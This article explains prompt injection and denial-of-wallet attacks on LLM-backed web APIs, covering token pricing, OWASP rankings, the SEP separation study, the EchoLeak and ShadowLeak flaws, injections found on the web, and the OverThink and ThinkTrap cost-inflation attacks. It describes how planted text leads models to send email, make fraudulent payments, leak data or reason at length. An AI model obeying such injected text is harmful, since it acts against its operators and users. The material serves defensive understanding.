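# Prompt injection and denial-of-wallet attacks on LLM-backed web APIs, and the defences that hold up

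## What an LLM-backed web API is and what a request costs

A web API (application programming interface) is an internet address where a program can send a request and get data back. An LLM-backed web API produces some of that data with a large language model (LLM), a program trained on text to continue whatever text it receives. Support chats on shopping sites work this way, as do services that summarise documents or sort email. Many operators (the people or companies that run these services) rent the model from a provider such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google instead of running it themselves, and the provider charges by the amount of text the model processes.

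Much of that text comes from people other than the operator, which makes two attacks possible. In prompt injection, untrusted text makes the model act against the intent of the operator or the user. In a denial-of-wallet attack, an attacker makes the operator pay for large amounts of metered computing. Both exploit ordinary steps in handling a request.

### The path of one request

Suppose a customer types "Where is my parcel?" into a shop's support chat. The browser sends the message in an ordinary web request to the shop's support endpoint, the address in its API that handles chat.

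The shop's server now builds a much longer text around the message. The text starts with the system prompt, the operator's standing instructions, which tell the model to answer only questions about orders and returns and never to promise a refund. The earlier messages of the conversation follow, because the model keeps nothing from one call to the next. Some providers store the conversation for the operator, but the model still has to process it again. The server may also search a collection of documents, such as help pages and product reviews, and paste in the passages that best match the question, a step developers call retrieval.

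The server sends the whole text to the provider with an API key, a secret string that identifies the account to bill. The browser never needs this key, and an operator who leaves it in the page's code exposes it to every visitor. The provider splits the text into tokens, which are often short words or parts of words, and the model generates its output one token at a time.

In this case the model cannot answer yet, because the text doesn't include the parcel's location. But the operator has also sent a list of tools, which are functions the server can run on request, and one of them looks up deliveries. The model therefore outputs a tool call, which is a request that the server run the lookup with a given order number. The server runs it, gets a result from the courier's system, and sends the provider a second request containing everything from the first plus the tool call and its result.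 The model then writes an answer, which the server passes to the browser. A program that repeats this loop and lets the model choose the actions is called an agent.

By the second request the input has many authors. The token counts below are invented for illustration and add up to 2,000.

| Part of the input | Tokens | Who can write it |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | 400 | The operator |
| Tool definitions | 250 | The operator, or the supplier of a connected tool |
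| Conversation history | 350 | The user and the model, whose earlier replies may repeat untrusted text |
| New message | 50 | The user |
| Retrieved documents | 700 | Whoever wrote them: staff, reviewers, strangers on the web |
| Tool call and tool result | 250 | The model writes the call; whoever controls the tool, or can store text in it, writes the result |

All of this reaches the model as one sequence of tokens. Providers' formats mark which parts came from the operator, the user or a tool, but the marks are themselves tokens in the sequence. The model has no separate channel for instructions, so it may follow a command from any row of the table. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026), a survey of security in LLM-backed web applications, observes that earlier surveys of web security generally assumed deterministic processing and clear trust boundaries.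 Neither assumption holds when a server combines a stranger's product review with its own instructions.

The context window is the maximum number of tokens a model can handle in one call, input and output together. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives a window of 1,050,000 tokens, of which at most 922,000 can be input and 128,000 output. The 2,000-token support request fills about 0.2% of that window, so the model's own limit does very little to keep an ordinary request small.

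### What the operator pays

Providers set one price for input tokens and a higher one for output tokens. The cost of a single call is

C = p·r_in + o·r_out

where p is the number of input tokens, r_in the price of one input token, o the number of output tokens and r_out the price of one output token. Take a call with 2,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens, at illustrative prices of $3 and $15 per million. The input costs 2,000 × $3 / 1,000,000 = $0.006, the output costs 500 × $15 / 1,000,000 = $0.0075, and the call costs $0.0135. Output makes up a fifth of the tokens and more than half of the cost. Ten thousand such calls a day come to $135.

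The parcel question cost more than that because the lookup needed a separate call. If that earlier call had 1,750 input tokens and 50 output tokens, it added $0.006, for a total of $0.0195. The operator paid for two calls to answer one short message, and the second call processed everything in the first again. In a long agent session, this repetition can account for most of the bill.

The illustrative prices are those listed for Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Anthropic's *Claude Model Pricing* (2026). The same 2,500-token call can cost far more or far less on other models, from 0.05 to 4.5 cents at standard list prices in early December 2026 (OpenAI; Google; Google Cloud; Anthropic, *Claude Fable 5.2*).

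| Model | Provider | Input, per million | Output, per million | Cost of the example call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | OpenAI | $0.10 | $0.50 | $0.00045 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (price to the end of 2026) | Google | $0.75 | $3.75 | $0.0034 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google Cloud | $4 | $20 | $0.018 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | $8 | $40 | $0.036 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | $10 | $50 | $0.045 |

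An operator's choice of model can thus change the cost of the same traffic, hostile or not, by a factor of a hundred.

Tool definitions count towards the input tokens, p, according to Anthropic's documentation, so the operator pays for them even when the model calls no tool. The output tokens, o, include reasoning tokens, which a model generates while working towards an answer and which the customer may never see. Google labels its output price as "including thinking tokens", and OpenAI says that raising the reasoning effort doesn't change the price per token but can change how many tokens the model uses. The 500 output tokens in the example would have to cover both the reasoning and the reply.

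The formula leaves out some charges. For most of its models, OpenAI charges $10 per thousand web searches and bills the text they return at the model's ordinary token rate. Each search therefore adds one cent, nearly as much as the whole example call, plus the charge for the returned text. The formula also leaves out the discount for caching, so it overstates the cost of calls that share a long opening. When successive calls begin with the same text, the provider can reuse earlier work and charge less for that part, between a tenth and a fortieth of the normal input price on the Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 price lists.

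### Where an attacker can stand

An attacker's options depend mostly on which part of the input they can write. An anonymous user of the support chat writes the new message and a share of the history. That is enough for direct prompt injection, in which the user tries to make the model ignore the operator's rules, disclose the system prompt or call a tool for a purpose the operator never intended. The potential damage depends on the tools. An attacker can steal far more through a model that can look up any order than through one that can only look up the user's own parcel. The user can also raise the operator's bill by sending many messages, long messages or messages that call for long answers. But these requests all pass through the operator's server, which can count and refuse them.

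An attacker can reach the model without contacting the API by planting instructions in a product review or web page. When another user's question causes the server to retrieve that text, it enters that user's conversation. This is indirect prompt injection, and the victim may well be the customer rather than the shop. It can also raise the operator's bill, because the operator pays for retrieved text as input and the instructions may prompt a longer answer or further tool calls. However, the attacker cannot make the server fetch the page and may never learn whether it did.

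An attacker who controls a connected tool, such as the courier's tracking system, can reach the model more reliably, because the model requests data from that tool as part of its normal work. *Persistent Billable State* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) studies this attacker. The operator has already approved the tool, and its name and description stay the same. The attacker changes only the content of the tool's results, and can adapt later results to the requests that arrive. They have no API key and cannot change the user's task, the system prompt or the budget settings, but they can still do both kinds of harm. A tool result can carry injected instructions, and a long result that is plausible and correctly formatted can add to the bill simply by staying in the conversation. Zhang and colleagues therefore treat denial of wallet as an economic goal, and indirect prompt injection as one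 possible means to it. A filter that checks only for hostile instructions could miss a result that is harmful only because it is long.

Someone with a stolen API key can send requests straight to the provider, which bills the operator for them. These requests bypass the shop's website and the safeguards on the operator's server, such as limits on message length or on requests per user. The harm to the operator is the bill. The theft does not in itself lead to prompt injection in the support chat, because the attacker's requests do not enter customers' conversations.

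### How OWASP defines the two attacks

The definitions that practitioners cite most often come from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation that publishes ranked lists of software risks. Its 2025 list for LLM applications ranks prompt injection first, as LLM01:2025, and describes it as a vulnerability that occurs when "user prompts alter the LLM's behavior or output in unintended ways". OWASP meant this to include cases like the product review and the tracking system, although "user prompts", taken literally, would exclude them. According to SC Media, OWASP's 2023 description stayed close to jailbreaks, in which users get a model to ignore its safety rules, and the 2025 edition distinguished more clearly between direct and indirect injection.

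OWASP lists denial of wallet as one of seven examples under *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption*, which concerns applications that allow "excessive and uncontrolled inferences" (an inference is one run of the model). The other examples include floods of input that slow a service down and repeated queries that copy a model's behaviour. OWASP describes denial of wallet as attackers starting a high volume of operations to exploit pay-per-use pricing. That description fits an anonymous user with a script better than it fits a tool that returns one oversized result.

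Both ideas have precedents in web security. Singh and colleagues match prompt injection with older instruction-injection weaknesses such as SQL injection, in which text typed into a form runs as a database command. They match unbounded consumption with resource exhaustion and economic denial of service.

OWASP (2026) published a new edition of the list in early August 2026. The two definitions changed little, judging by the wording in Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. Prompt injection stayed first in the ranking, but unbounded consumption rose from tenth place to sixth. *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a comparison of the two editions by the security firm Citadelo, links the rise to reasoning models and to agents that turn one request into many operations. It adds that limiting the size or number of requests is no longer enough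 on its own. The new edition also widened the entry on system prompt leakage to cover tool definitions and other hidden context. SC Media's *OWASP Updates Top 10 Security Risks for LLM Applications* says developers should assume that outsiders can discover such text and should keep credentials out of it.

Prompt injection ranks first on OWASP's list because of expert opinion. Citadelo reports that OWASP collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and gave them a quarter of the weight in the ranking, with the larger share going to a community vote. On incident counts alone, prompt injection would have dropped out of the top ten. OWASP's explanation, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine, is that teams "fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". That may be right, but the count alone isn't enough to confirm it, because it would also be low if practitioners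 overrated the threat or if victims seldom filed their cases as software vulnerabilities.

### Where "denial of wallet" comes from

The term "denial of wallet" predates commercial LLM services. It comes from serverless computing, in which a developer uploads a function, a cloud platform runs it whenever a request arrives, and the developer pays for the running time. An ordinary denial-of-service attack floods a server until it can no longer respond. A serverless platform handles the flood by running more copies of the function, so the service stays up and the developer pays for the extra running time.

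Kelly, Glavin and Barrett (2021) describe their paper *Denial of Wallet* as the first academic analysis of the attack, which they define as "the intentional mass, and continual, invocation of serverless functions" that exhausts the victim's finances. They note that one of the term's earliest published uses was in an OWASP report on serverless risks, and that people previously spoke of "financial exhaustion attacks" or "denial of capital". The underlying idea goes back to a 2008 blog post by Hoff on "economic denial of sustainability" in cloud computing, which *A Comprehensive Review of Denial of Wallet Attacks in Serverless Architectures* (2025) lists among its references.

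When Kelly and colleagues wrote, nobody had publicly recorded a denial-of-wallet attack, so they reasoned from what was known about denial of service. Two of their points also apply to LLMs. First, the damage accumulates, so an attacker doesn't need to overwhelm the service at any one moment. Second, limiting running time or request rate may only replace a large bill with an outage, because a service that stops at its limit also stops for legitimate users. The billing unit has changed from running time to tokens.

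## How text in a prompt can redirect a model

When the shop's server pastes a product review into the input, the developers mean the review as material for an answer, but nothing inside the model corresponds to that intention. The model repeatedly uses all the tokens so far to compute which token is likely to come next, and any of those tokens can change the result, whoever wrote them.

Developers train chat models to follow instructions, because a model that merely continues text makes a poor assistant. *Can LLMs Separate Instructions from Data?* (Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2024) points out that instructions can appear anywhere in such a model's input, whether in a system prompt or in a user's message. The training therefore strengthens the model's tendency to comply without limiting it to instructions from one trusted part of the input.

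Their opening example involves no attacker. They simulated an email client using one of Microsoft's Phi-3 models. The system prompt let the model send email at the user's request and told it to ignore any commands inside the messages. The user asked only for a summary. One message, from a colleague planning a team event, asked its recipient to confirm by email. The colleague meant the request for a human reader, but the model called the function that sends email.

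In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) offer an explanation of why the role labels in providers' formats, such as user or tool, do not prevent prompt injection. They built probes that estimate, from a model's internal states, which role the model assigns to a piece of text. The model relied more on the text's style than on its label. It treated a command in a web page as a user's request if it sounded like one, even though the format marked it as a tool result. The degree of role confusion, measured before the model generated any tokens, predicted whether an attack would succeed.

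### How well models separate instructions from data

Zverev and colleagues set out to measure the problem. They treat a model as a function g with two inputs, a task s (the instructions) and some data d. They add a short, unrelated instruction x, which they call a probe, and compare the model's behaviour when the probe sits in the data with its behaviour when the probe sits among the instructions:

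separation(g) = average of D( g(s, x + d), g(s + x, d) )

D measures how much two output distributions differ, and the average covers many combinations of task, data and probe. A model that kept data strictly apart from instructions would score high, because it would carry out the probe when it appeared in the instructions and only process it when it appeared in the data. A model that joined its two inputs end to end would score zero, because moving the probe across the join would not change the output distribution.

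Outsiders often cannot see a commercial model's output probabilities, so the researchers use a stand-in for D. Each probe has a one-word answer that would rarely appear otherwise. For example, one task is to classify a passage about a product launch as positive, negative or neutral, and the probe is "What is a group of crows called?" If "murder" appears in the output, the model has almost certainly answered the probe. Suppose a model answers 800 probes when they are in its instructions, and 600 of those same probes when they are in the data. It left 200 of the 800 unanswered in the data, so its separation score is 200/800, or 25%. The utility score is the share of all probes that the model answers when they are in the instructions, which shows whether it can do the tasks at all.

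The dataset, called SEP, has 9,160 such cases. The researchers ran it on nine models, with the system prompt standing in for the instructions and the user's message for the data. They then tried to improve the scores by rewording the prompt and by fine-tuning, which means further training on examples of the desired behaviour. Some of the results, in per cent:

| Model | Separation, original | Separation, best prompt | Separation, fine-tuned | Utility, original | Utility, best prompt | Utility, fine-tuned |
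|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 73.2 | 92.4 | 95.0 | 36.7 | 15.3 | 30.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | 56.6 | 89.5 | not tested | 79.2 | 83.2 | not tested |
| Llama-3 (8B) | 30.8 | 49.8 | 98.4 | 86.0 | 74.0 | 51.6 |
| GPT-4 | 20.8 | 95.3 | not tested | 83.3 | 96.6 | not tested |
| Phi-3-mini | 13.3 | 30.8 | 97.0 | 84.8 | 86.2 | 69.2 |
| Average of the seven open models | 37.5 | 52.6 | 95.5 | 67.8 | 62.3 | 50.0 |

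Without any defence, the best model still followed about a quarter of the probes, or test instructions, placed in the data, and the worst followed nearly nine in ten. Telling the models which part of the input to follow helped some of them a lot and others hardly at all. Fine-tuning made every model it was applied to better at separating instructions from data, but those models then answered fewer of the probes they were supposed to answer. Even with its best prompt, GPT-4 followed hundreds of probes that the prompt had told it to treat as data.

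The test's design may have made the original scores worse. Developers train models to respond to user messages, so a user message is an awkward stand-in for passive data, as Zverev and colleagues acknowledge. *SecOPD* (2026), which uses the same test, warns that word matching can overstate obedience, since the answer word may occur inside a longer word or the model may quote the probe without following it. GPT-4's improvement is also uncertain because GPT-4 generated much of the dataset, and all nine models are now old. I would put more weight on the general pattern, that no model reliably separated instructions from data while remaining fully useful, than on any single percentage.

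In this test, the smaller or older model in each family tended to separate better, perhaps because larger models can do both the assigned task and the probe in the same reply. *The Curse of Helpfulness* (2026) also reports an inverse scaling law for harmless text that looks like an instruction, such as a to-do note or a formatting hint left in a document.

### Why the cure for SQL injection does not carry over

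Singh and colleagues compared prompt injection to SQL injection, and the comparison holds for the cause. Suppose the shop also lets visitors look up an order by typing its number into a form. In the unsafe version, the server pastes the visitor's entry into the text of a database command. The database then parses the whole string and cannot distinguish the entry from the rest of the command. Certain words and punctuation marks end or extend a command, so an entry that contains them can change what the command does.

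With a parameterised query, the server first sends the command with a placeholder for the order number, and the database parses it and fixes its structure. The database then inserts the visitor's entry, which it treats as a value whatever the entry contains. An entry full of command words therefore matches no order. This method doesn't depend on recognising attacks, so it needs no list of dangerous entries.

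A call to an LLM has no equivalent stage. The model cannot interpret the instructions first and then treat the data as inert values, because it has to interpret the data to summarise it or answer questions about it. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, attribute the difference to grammar. SQL's grammar lets a parser distinguish code from values, but nothing in English grammar marks a sentence as a command to the model. "Please confirm by Friday" may be an order, a quotation or a line in a document that needs translating. An operator can put tags around a review to mark it as data, which may help, but the model has only a learned tendency to respect them.

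The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) considers it dangerous to compare prompt injection to SQL injection. David C, its technical director for platforms research, argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025) that the comparison leads experienced web developers to expect a complete fix. David C prefers to call an LLM an "inherently confusable deputy". In security, a confused deputy is a program tricked into using its privileges for someone who has fewer. Developers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but David C argues that with an LLM they can only reduce the likelihood and impact of an attack, and that an LLM may be the wrong tool for a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk. SQL injection became rare only after a decade of breaches had led to better defaults, and David C fears a similar wave of breaches in applications built on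 LLMs.

Opinions differ on whether the limit is permanent. Narisetty and colleagues cite the SEP results as evidence that developers cannot enforce the separation inside the model and must enforce it outside. That claim goes further than the results. Zverev and colleagues write that experiments can never prove such a separation impossible, and they hope for new architectures, an approach that *ASIDE* (2025) pursues. David C says only that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, similarly writes of Google's own products that indirect injection is not a problem "you 'solve' and move on". The practical advice for an operator choosing a design today is the same whichever view is right, because no model on sale comes with a guaranteed boundary.

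### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaking

Rijo (2026) reports in *Explaining prompt injection* that the company Preamble privately disclosed prompt injection to OpenAI in May 2022, calling it "command injection". That September, the data scientist Riley Goodside showed publicly that GPT-3 would abandon a translation task when the text to be translated contained a competing instruction. A day later, Willison (2022) proposed the term "prompt injection" in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, by analogy with SQL injection. Within the week, he wrote in *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection* (2022) that he knew how to beat SQL injection but had "no idea how to reliably beat prompt injection".

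Kai Greshake and five co-authors described indirect prompt injection in February 2023, showing that instructions in retrieved content could compromise applications the attacker had never accessed. David C gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate hides text in their CV telling the model to approve the application, and the recruiter gets the wrong answer even though the candidate never used the system.

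Some cases fall between direct and indirect injection. For example, a user may paste in an email without knowing that it contains a stranger's instructions. These arrive in the user's own message, as in direct injection, but the user is the victim. A defence that trusts everything in the user's message will miss them.

Jailbreaking attacks a model's safety rules, which limit what it may do for anyone. Prompt injection gives the model orders from someone who has no authority to give them, and the orders themselves can be harmless. Training a model to refuse harmful requests would not have stopped the simulated email client, because sending a confirmation email is harmless. The two attacks overlap in practice because a direct injection may use jailbreak language to get past the operator's rules. Writers also use the terms loosely, and Google describes direct injection as a user "jailbreaking"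 a chatbot.

### What an injection can do to a web API

An injection can make the model disclose text from its input, which may include a system prompt, a customer's address or passages from internal documents, as well as any data its tools can reach. A direct attacker can read whatever appears in the reply. An indirect attacker also needs a way to get the data out, because the reply goes to someone else. Rijo recounts that Willison later named the dangerous combination the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out. If an operator removes any one of these, an indirect attacker can no longer steal data this way.

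An injection can also make the model call a tool the user did not want called. If the support chat can issue refunds, for example, an injection puts money at risk. David C suggests assuming the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the same tools. Narisetty and colleagues treat harmful text from a chatbot as a content problem but harmful actions by an agent as an authorisation problem, and the operator can examine an action before it takes effect.

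The third outcome is extra computation at the operator's expense. The attacker needs neither secrets nor a way to send data out. This outcome is the easiest of the three to overlook, because the reply may look normal to the customer and the only sign may be a larger token count.

### EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot

The best-documented case in a widely used service is EchoLeak, a vulnerability that the security company Aim Security found in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions using an organisation's emails and files. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), the entry in a Spanish public register of vulnerabilities, gives the official description of EchoLeak as an "AI command injection" that lets an unauthorised attacker disclose information over a network.

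*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) breaks the case into four parts. An outsider could email the organisation, Copilot had access to the organisation's content, it followed instructions in text it retrieved, and data could leave in a request that the attacker could observe. Each part is ordinary in an email assistant, and the flaw lay in the combination. Aim's researchers, quoted in TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit*, objected that an "underprivileged email" should not be able to relate to privileged data. This is another example of the confused deputy, since Copilot used its privileges on behalf of the email's author.

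Microsoft rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10 (critical), while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5 (high). Both records describe an attack that requires no privileges and no action by the user. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, according to Field Effect's *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025), so customers had nothing to install. The public record followed on 11 June.

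Researchers demonstrated the whole EchoLeak attack chain under controlled conditions, and Microsoft reported no known exploitation against customers, so Rijo overstates the case in calling it the "first industrial-scale casualty" of prompt injection. The severity scores describe what an attacker could have done. EchoLeak does establish that a large company's production service had the weakness. Researchers demonstrated a similar attack, ShadowLeak, on ChatGPT's Deep Research feature when a user had connected it to Gmail. The outgoing request came from OpenAI's servers, so the victim's browser and the employer's monitoring software might have shown no trace of it. OpenAI fixed the flaw in August 2025, again with no evidence of a public campaign against victims. Because of where the request came from, the lack of known victims is weaker evidence that nobody was attacked than it would be for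 an attack that leaves traces on the victim's own machine.

### Injected text on the open web

Anyone can publish a web page, so the open web is the easiest place to look for indirect injection attempts. Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and Pellegrino (2026) published the largest academic count in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*. They searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for nearly 4,000 known phrases. They then reviewed the matches to exclude tutorials and news articles about prompt injection.

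Khodayari and colleagues confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts, out of 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts. That is about one address in 124,000 and one host in 87,000. They call the practice widespread, but a crawler picking pages at random would very rarely find an injection. The count is a lower bound because it misses unfamiliar or non-English wording, pages behind a login, and sites that show the text only to AI agents. Agents also don't pick pages at random, and an attacker can try to put a page where they will look.

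Searches of two other internet-scanning services brought the total to 15,387 injections, which the researchers sorted by apparent aim. One injection can count under several aims.

| Apparent aim | Injections | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt or degrade the AI system | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Protect personal or copyrighted material from reuse | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Detect AI bots | 3,096 | 245 |
| Override instructions, with no clear further purpose | 2,632 | 121 |
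| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 | 139 |
| Extract secrets or the system prompt | 13 | 10 |

Many of these injections come from site owners who resent automated readers. In the Common Crawl sample, site owners had placed about 81% of the injections on their own sites, and most injections sat in parts of a page that a browser never displays. The attempts at theft that dominate security advisories were rare. Disruption was by far the most common aim, usually through instructions to produce corrupted or pointless output, and some of these instructions called for enough text to exhaust the model's context window. The operator of a service that reads the web could pay for such output even if the site owner has never heard of the service.

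The researchers tested a sample of 100 injections by having 13 models summarise the pages containing them in four formats, for a total of 5,200 runs. The models followed the injected instruction in 81 runs, or 1.6%. The rate was highest, at 3.9%, when the page was reduced to plain text, probably because that removes the signs that a passage was hidden from human readers. Small models reached 8% on plain text. Rates were lower on pages in their original markup, partly because many of those pages were too long for some models and produced errors instead of answers. In six runs, the model pointed out the injection but still followed it.

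Small models did worst in this test, whereas in the SEP test the smaller model of a family often did better. This could be because SEP's probes are harmless questions, while most of the web injections are open instructions to drop the task, which larger models more often flagged as attacks. The models in the web test only wrote summaries and had no tools, so the test measured whether they followed the injections but could not show a theft or an unwanted purchase.

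Google's threat-intelligence staff ran a similar search of Common Crawl and found pranks, attempts to influence AI summaries, self-promotion, efforts to deter AI agents, and a small number of attempts at theft or destruction. One site tried to draw AI readers to a page that never stops loading, apparently to waste their resources. Individual site owners seemed to have written most of the injections, and Google saw little sign of the advanced methods that researchers had published. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* drew on these findings and others from the security company Forcepoint to describe a web slowly filling with "traps". Google found that injections it classed as malicious rose 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. But Khodayari and colleagues note that Google published no estimate of how common injections are, so the rise could be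 from a very small base.

Criminals have started to use the method too. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) describes two campaigns that the security company Zscaler documented. In one, a page posing as software documentation told coding agents to buy a $3 licence key by paying the attacker in cryptocurrency. In the other, a site impersonated a cryptocurrency service and told agents to treat it as the real one. Zscaler tested its own agent against the sites in a sandbox, using 26 models. Four models made the fraudulent payment, and two accepted the impostor as genuine, though only when they had no trusted reference to compare it with.

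Low success rates for text found on the web are weak evidence of how often a determined attacker would succeed. Rijo cites StakeBench, a June 2026 benchmark in which researchers wrote the attacks themselves and aimed them at two shopping agents. Indirect injection succeeded in 42% to 68% of trials.

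## How a single request can be made expensive

An attacker can raise an operator's bill without sending more requests, because the text of a request influences how much the model writes. The example call from earlier, with 2,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens, costs $0.0135. If a different text of the same length leads the model to generate 8,000 output tokens, the input still costs $0.006, but the output costs 8,000 × $15 / 1,000,000 = $0.12, for a total of $0.126, about nine times as much. A limit on requests per minute counts each of these calls as one request.

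Unless the operator has set a lower cap, GPT-6 Astra can generate up to 128,000 tokens in one call, which would cost $6.40 at its list price.

### Why long output is expensive to produce

*ThinkTrap* (Li, Wang et al., 2025) explains that a model handles a request in two stages. It first processes the whole input in one pass and stores the intermediate results, then runs another pass for each token of the reply. The 2,000 input tokens in the example take one pass, while 8,000 output tokens take about 8,000. Output therefore occupies the provider's hardware for longer than the same amount of input, which helps explain its higher price.

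The passes also get heavier as the reply grows, because a standard model compares each new token with all the tokens before it. With p input tokens and o output tokens, generating the reply takes roughly

p·o + o²/2

comparisons. That is about 1.1 million for the 500-token reply and 48 million for the 8,000-token reply. So the price of the call rises ninefold, the number of passes 16-fold and the number of comparisons 43-fold. Comparisons are only part of the work in each pass, and Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReasoningBomb*, include both kinds of growth in their cost formula. A customer's bill is thus only a rough guide to the load on the provider's machines.

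### Sponge examples

Before chatbots became common, *Sponge Examples* (Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) showed that inputs of the same size can require very different amounts of energy and time. Engineers had designed hardware and software to be efficient on average, which left a gap between the average and worst cases. Inputs that exploit this gap are called sponge examples because they soak up energy.

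The effect varied between tasks. Energy use on a graphics processor (GPU) at most roughly doubled on two tasks in which a language model only labels text, but rose 27-fold on a third. On four translation tasks, where the length of the output can vary, it rose by between 4 and 31 times. Shumailov and colleagues found that energy use rose mainly because the same number of characters can split into more tokens and because some inputs lead to much longer output.

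They also tested a commercial service, Microsoft's Azure translator. With inputs of only 50 characters, they raised its response time from about one millisecond to as much as six seconds, and some translations ran to thousands of characters. The translator still gave these translations confidence scores above 0.9. The researchers could not measure how much energy Microsoft used, and they assumed the attacker could send unlimited requests. Li and colleagues add that some sponge techniques do not work on today's chat models, which have a different architecture from the older translation models. Counting characters or requests still does not bound the amount of computation an API performs.

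### Reasoning without a fixed length

Reasoning models widen the gap, because the length of their reasoning depends on the input and can far exceed the length of the answer. Their reasoning can become excessive even without an attacker. The survey *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which models produced long, repetitive reasoning for sums as simple as 2 + 3. *Inducing Overthink* (2026) cites a study by Fan and colleagues in which reasoning models kept going over the same reasoning when a question lacked a necessary premise, instead of declining to answer. A customer who leaves out an important detail could therefore run up an unusual charge by accident.

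An operator also cannot reliably predict a request's cost from how hard the question looks. In *OverThink*, Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025) gave three reasoning models problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, and the models used an average of 8,923 reasoning tokens. They used more than twice as many on a kind of puzzle that most people would find far easier.

### OverThink: longer reasoning caused by retrieved text

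OverThink is a form of indirect prompt injection. The attacker adds text to a web page, document or code repository that an application retrieves, and this text makes the model reason for longer when answering another user's question. The attacker doesn't need access to the model's internals, but they need to be able to query the same model or a similar one in advance. Text developed on OpenAI's o1 increased DeepSeek-R1's reasoning 12-fold, so the attacker may not need to know which model the application uses.

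Kumar and colleagues tested nine models on questions from three datasets. FreshQA and SQuAD contain factual questions, and the researchers used 100 from each. Some of the results, before and after the attack:

| Model | FreshQA, reasoning tokens | FreshQA, accuracy | SQuAD, reasoning tokens | SQuAD, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 570 → 7,150 | 91% → 95% | 160 → 7,440 | 100% → 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 450 → 5,820 | 76% → 72% | 160 → 6,120 | 97% → 97% |
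| DeepSeek-R1 | 550 → 3,190 | 89% → 87% | 220 → 4,450 | 100% → 100% |
| GPT-5 | 560 → 3,610 | 84% → 80% | 150 → 2,940 | 100% → 99% |
| Claude 3.7 | 340 → 1,710 | 78% → 83% | 140 → 2,870 | 97% → 98% |
| Mistral | 1,050 → 3,600 | 60% → 60% | 260 → 3,490 | 99% → 98% |

The paper's best-known figure is the 46-fold increase in o1's token use on SQuAD. On FreshQA the increase was only 13-fold, yet o1 used almost as many tokens. The multiple is larger on SQuAD mainly because o1 needed little reasoning there without the attack.

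The multiples also overstate the effect on the bill, because reasoning is only part of it. The FreshQA requests contained more than 7,000 input tokens, which the operator would have paid for anyway. At the illustrative prices of $3 and $15 per million input and output tokens, o1's average FreshQA call would rise roughly fourfold, from about 3 cents to 13 cents. The average SQuAD call, which has very little input, would rise 34-fold, from about a third of a cent to 11 cents. The attack adds about 10 or 11 cents per call in both cases, and an operator will find that figure more useful than either multiple.

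Answers to the factual questions mostly stayed as accurate as before. The largest fall was for xAI's Grok on SQuAD, from 100% to 90%. Results were less consistent on the third dataset, MuSR, which requires several steps of reasoning about a long story. Changes in accuracy ranged from a 14-point fall to a 10-point rise, with an average fall of about three points across the nine models and three tasks. With only 150 questions across the three tasks, some of that variation is probably chance.

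A stronger variant of the attack raised GPT-5's reasoning on FreshQA to about 15,500 tokens, 27.7 times the normal amount. The model's accuracy stayed at 86%, but some replies contained traces of the inserted material, which a user might have noticed.

The attack also worked on coding agents. Reasoning tokens rose by up to 4.3 times in OpenAI's Codex, 2.8 times in Anthropic's Claude Code and 12.7 times in OpenCode, an open-source agent running the Kimi K2.6 model. The resulting programs passed all their tests. Codex's other output also grew, from about 2,700 tokens to 9,900, because it wrote extra files.

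Newer models did not resist better. Under attack, GPT-5 used about 3,600 reasoning tokens, compared with 2,180 for the older o3-mini. Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, used 3,900, compared with 1,710 for Claude 3.7. These are still modest amounts for one call. The experiments began after the application had retrieved the attacker's text, so they don't measure how often that would happen in practice.

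### ThinkTrap: long replies through the ordinary interface

The attacker in ThinkTrap sends requests to a model through its ordinary interface, without planting text anywhere, and can see only the replies and their length. Li and colleagues, who presented the work at the NDSS security conference in February 2026, tested eight models this way, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, an OpenAI model, Mistral's Magistral and DeepSeek R1.

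The researchers report finding short inputs that drew replies of around 4,000 tokens from every model. In the three cases they priced, the search cost between 2 and 44 cents. However, they cut off every reply at 4,096 tokens, so the "infinite thinking" in the paper's subtitle goes beyond what they measured on commercial services. A reply of that length would cost about 6 cents at the illustrative output price, and it isn't unusual for a reasoning model. In tests by Liu and colleagues, the open model Qwen3-32B used an average of 12,662 tokens on ordinary competition mathematics problems.

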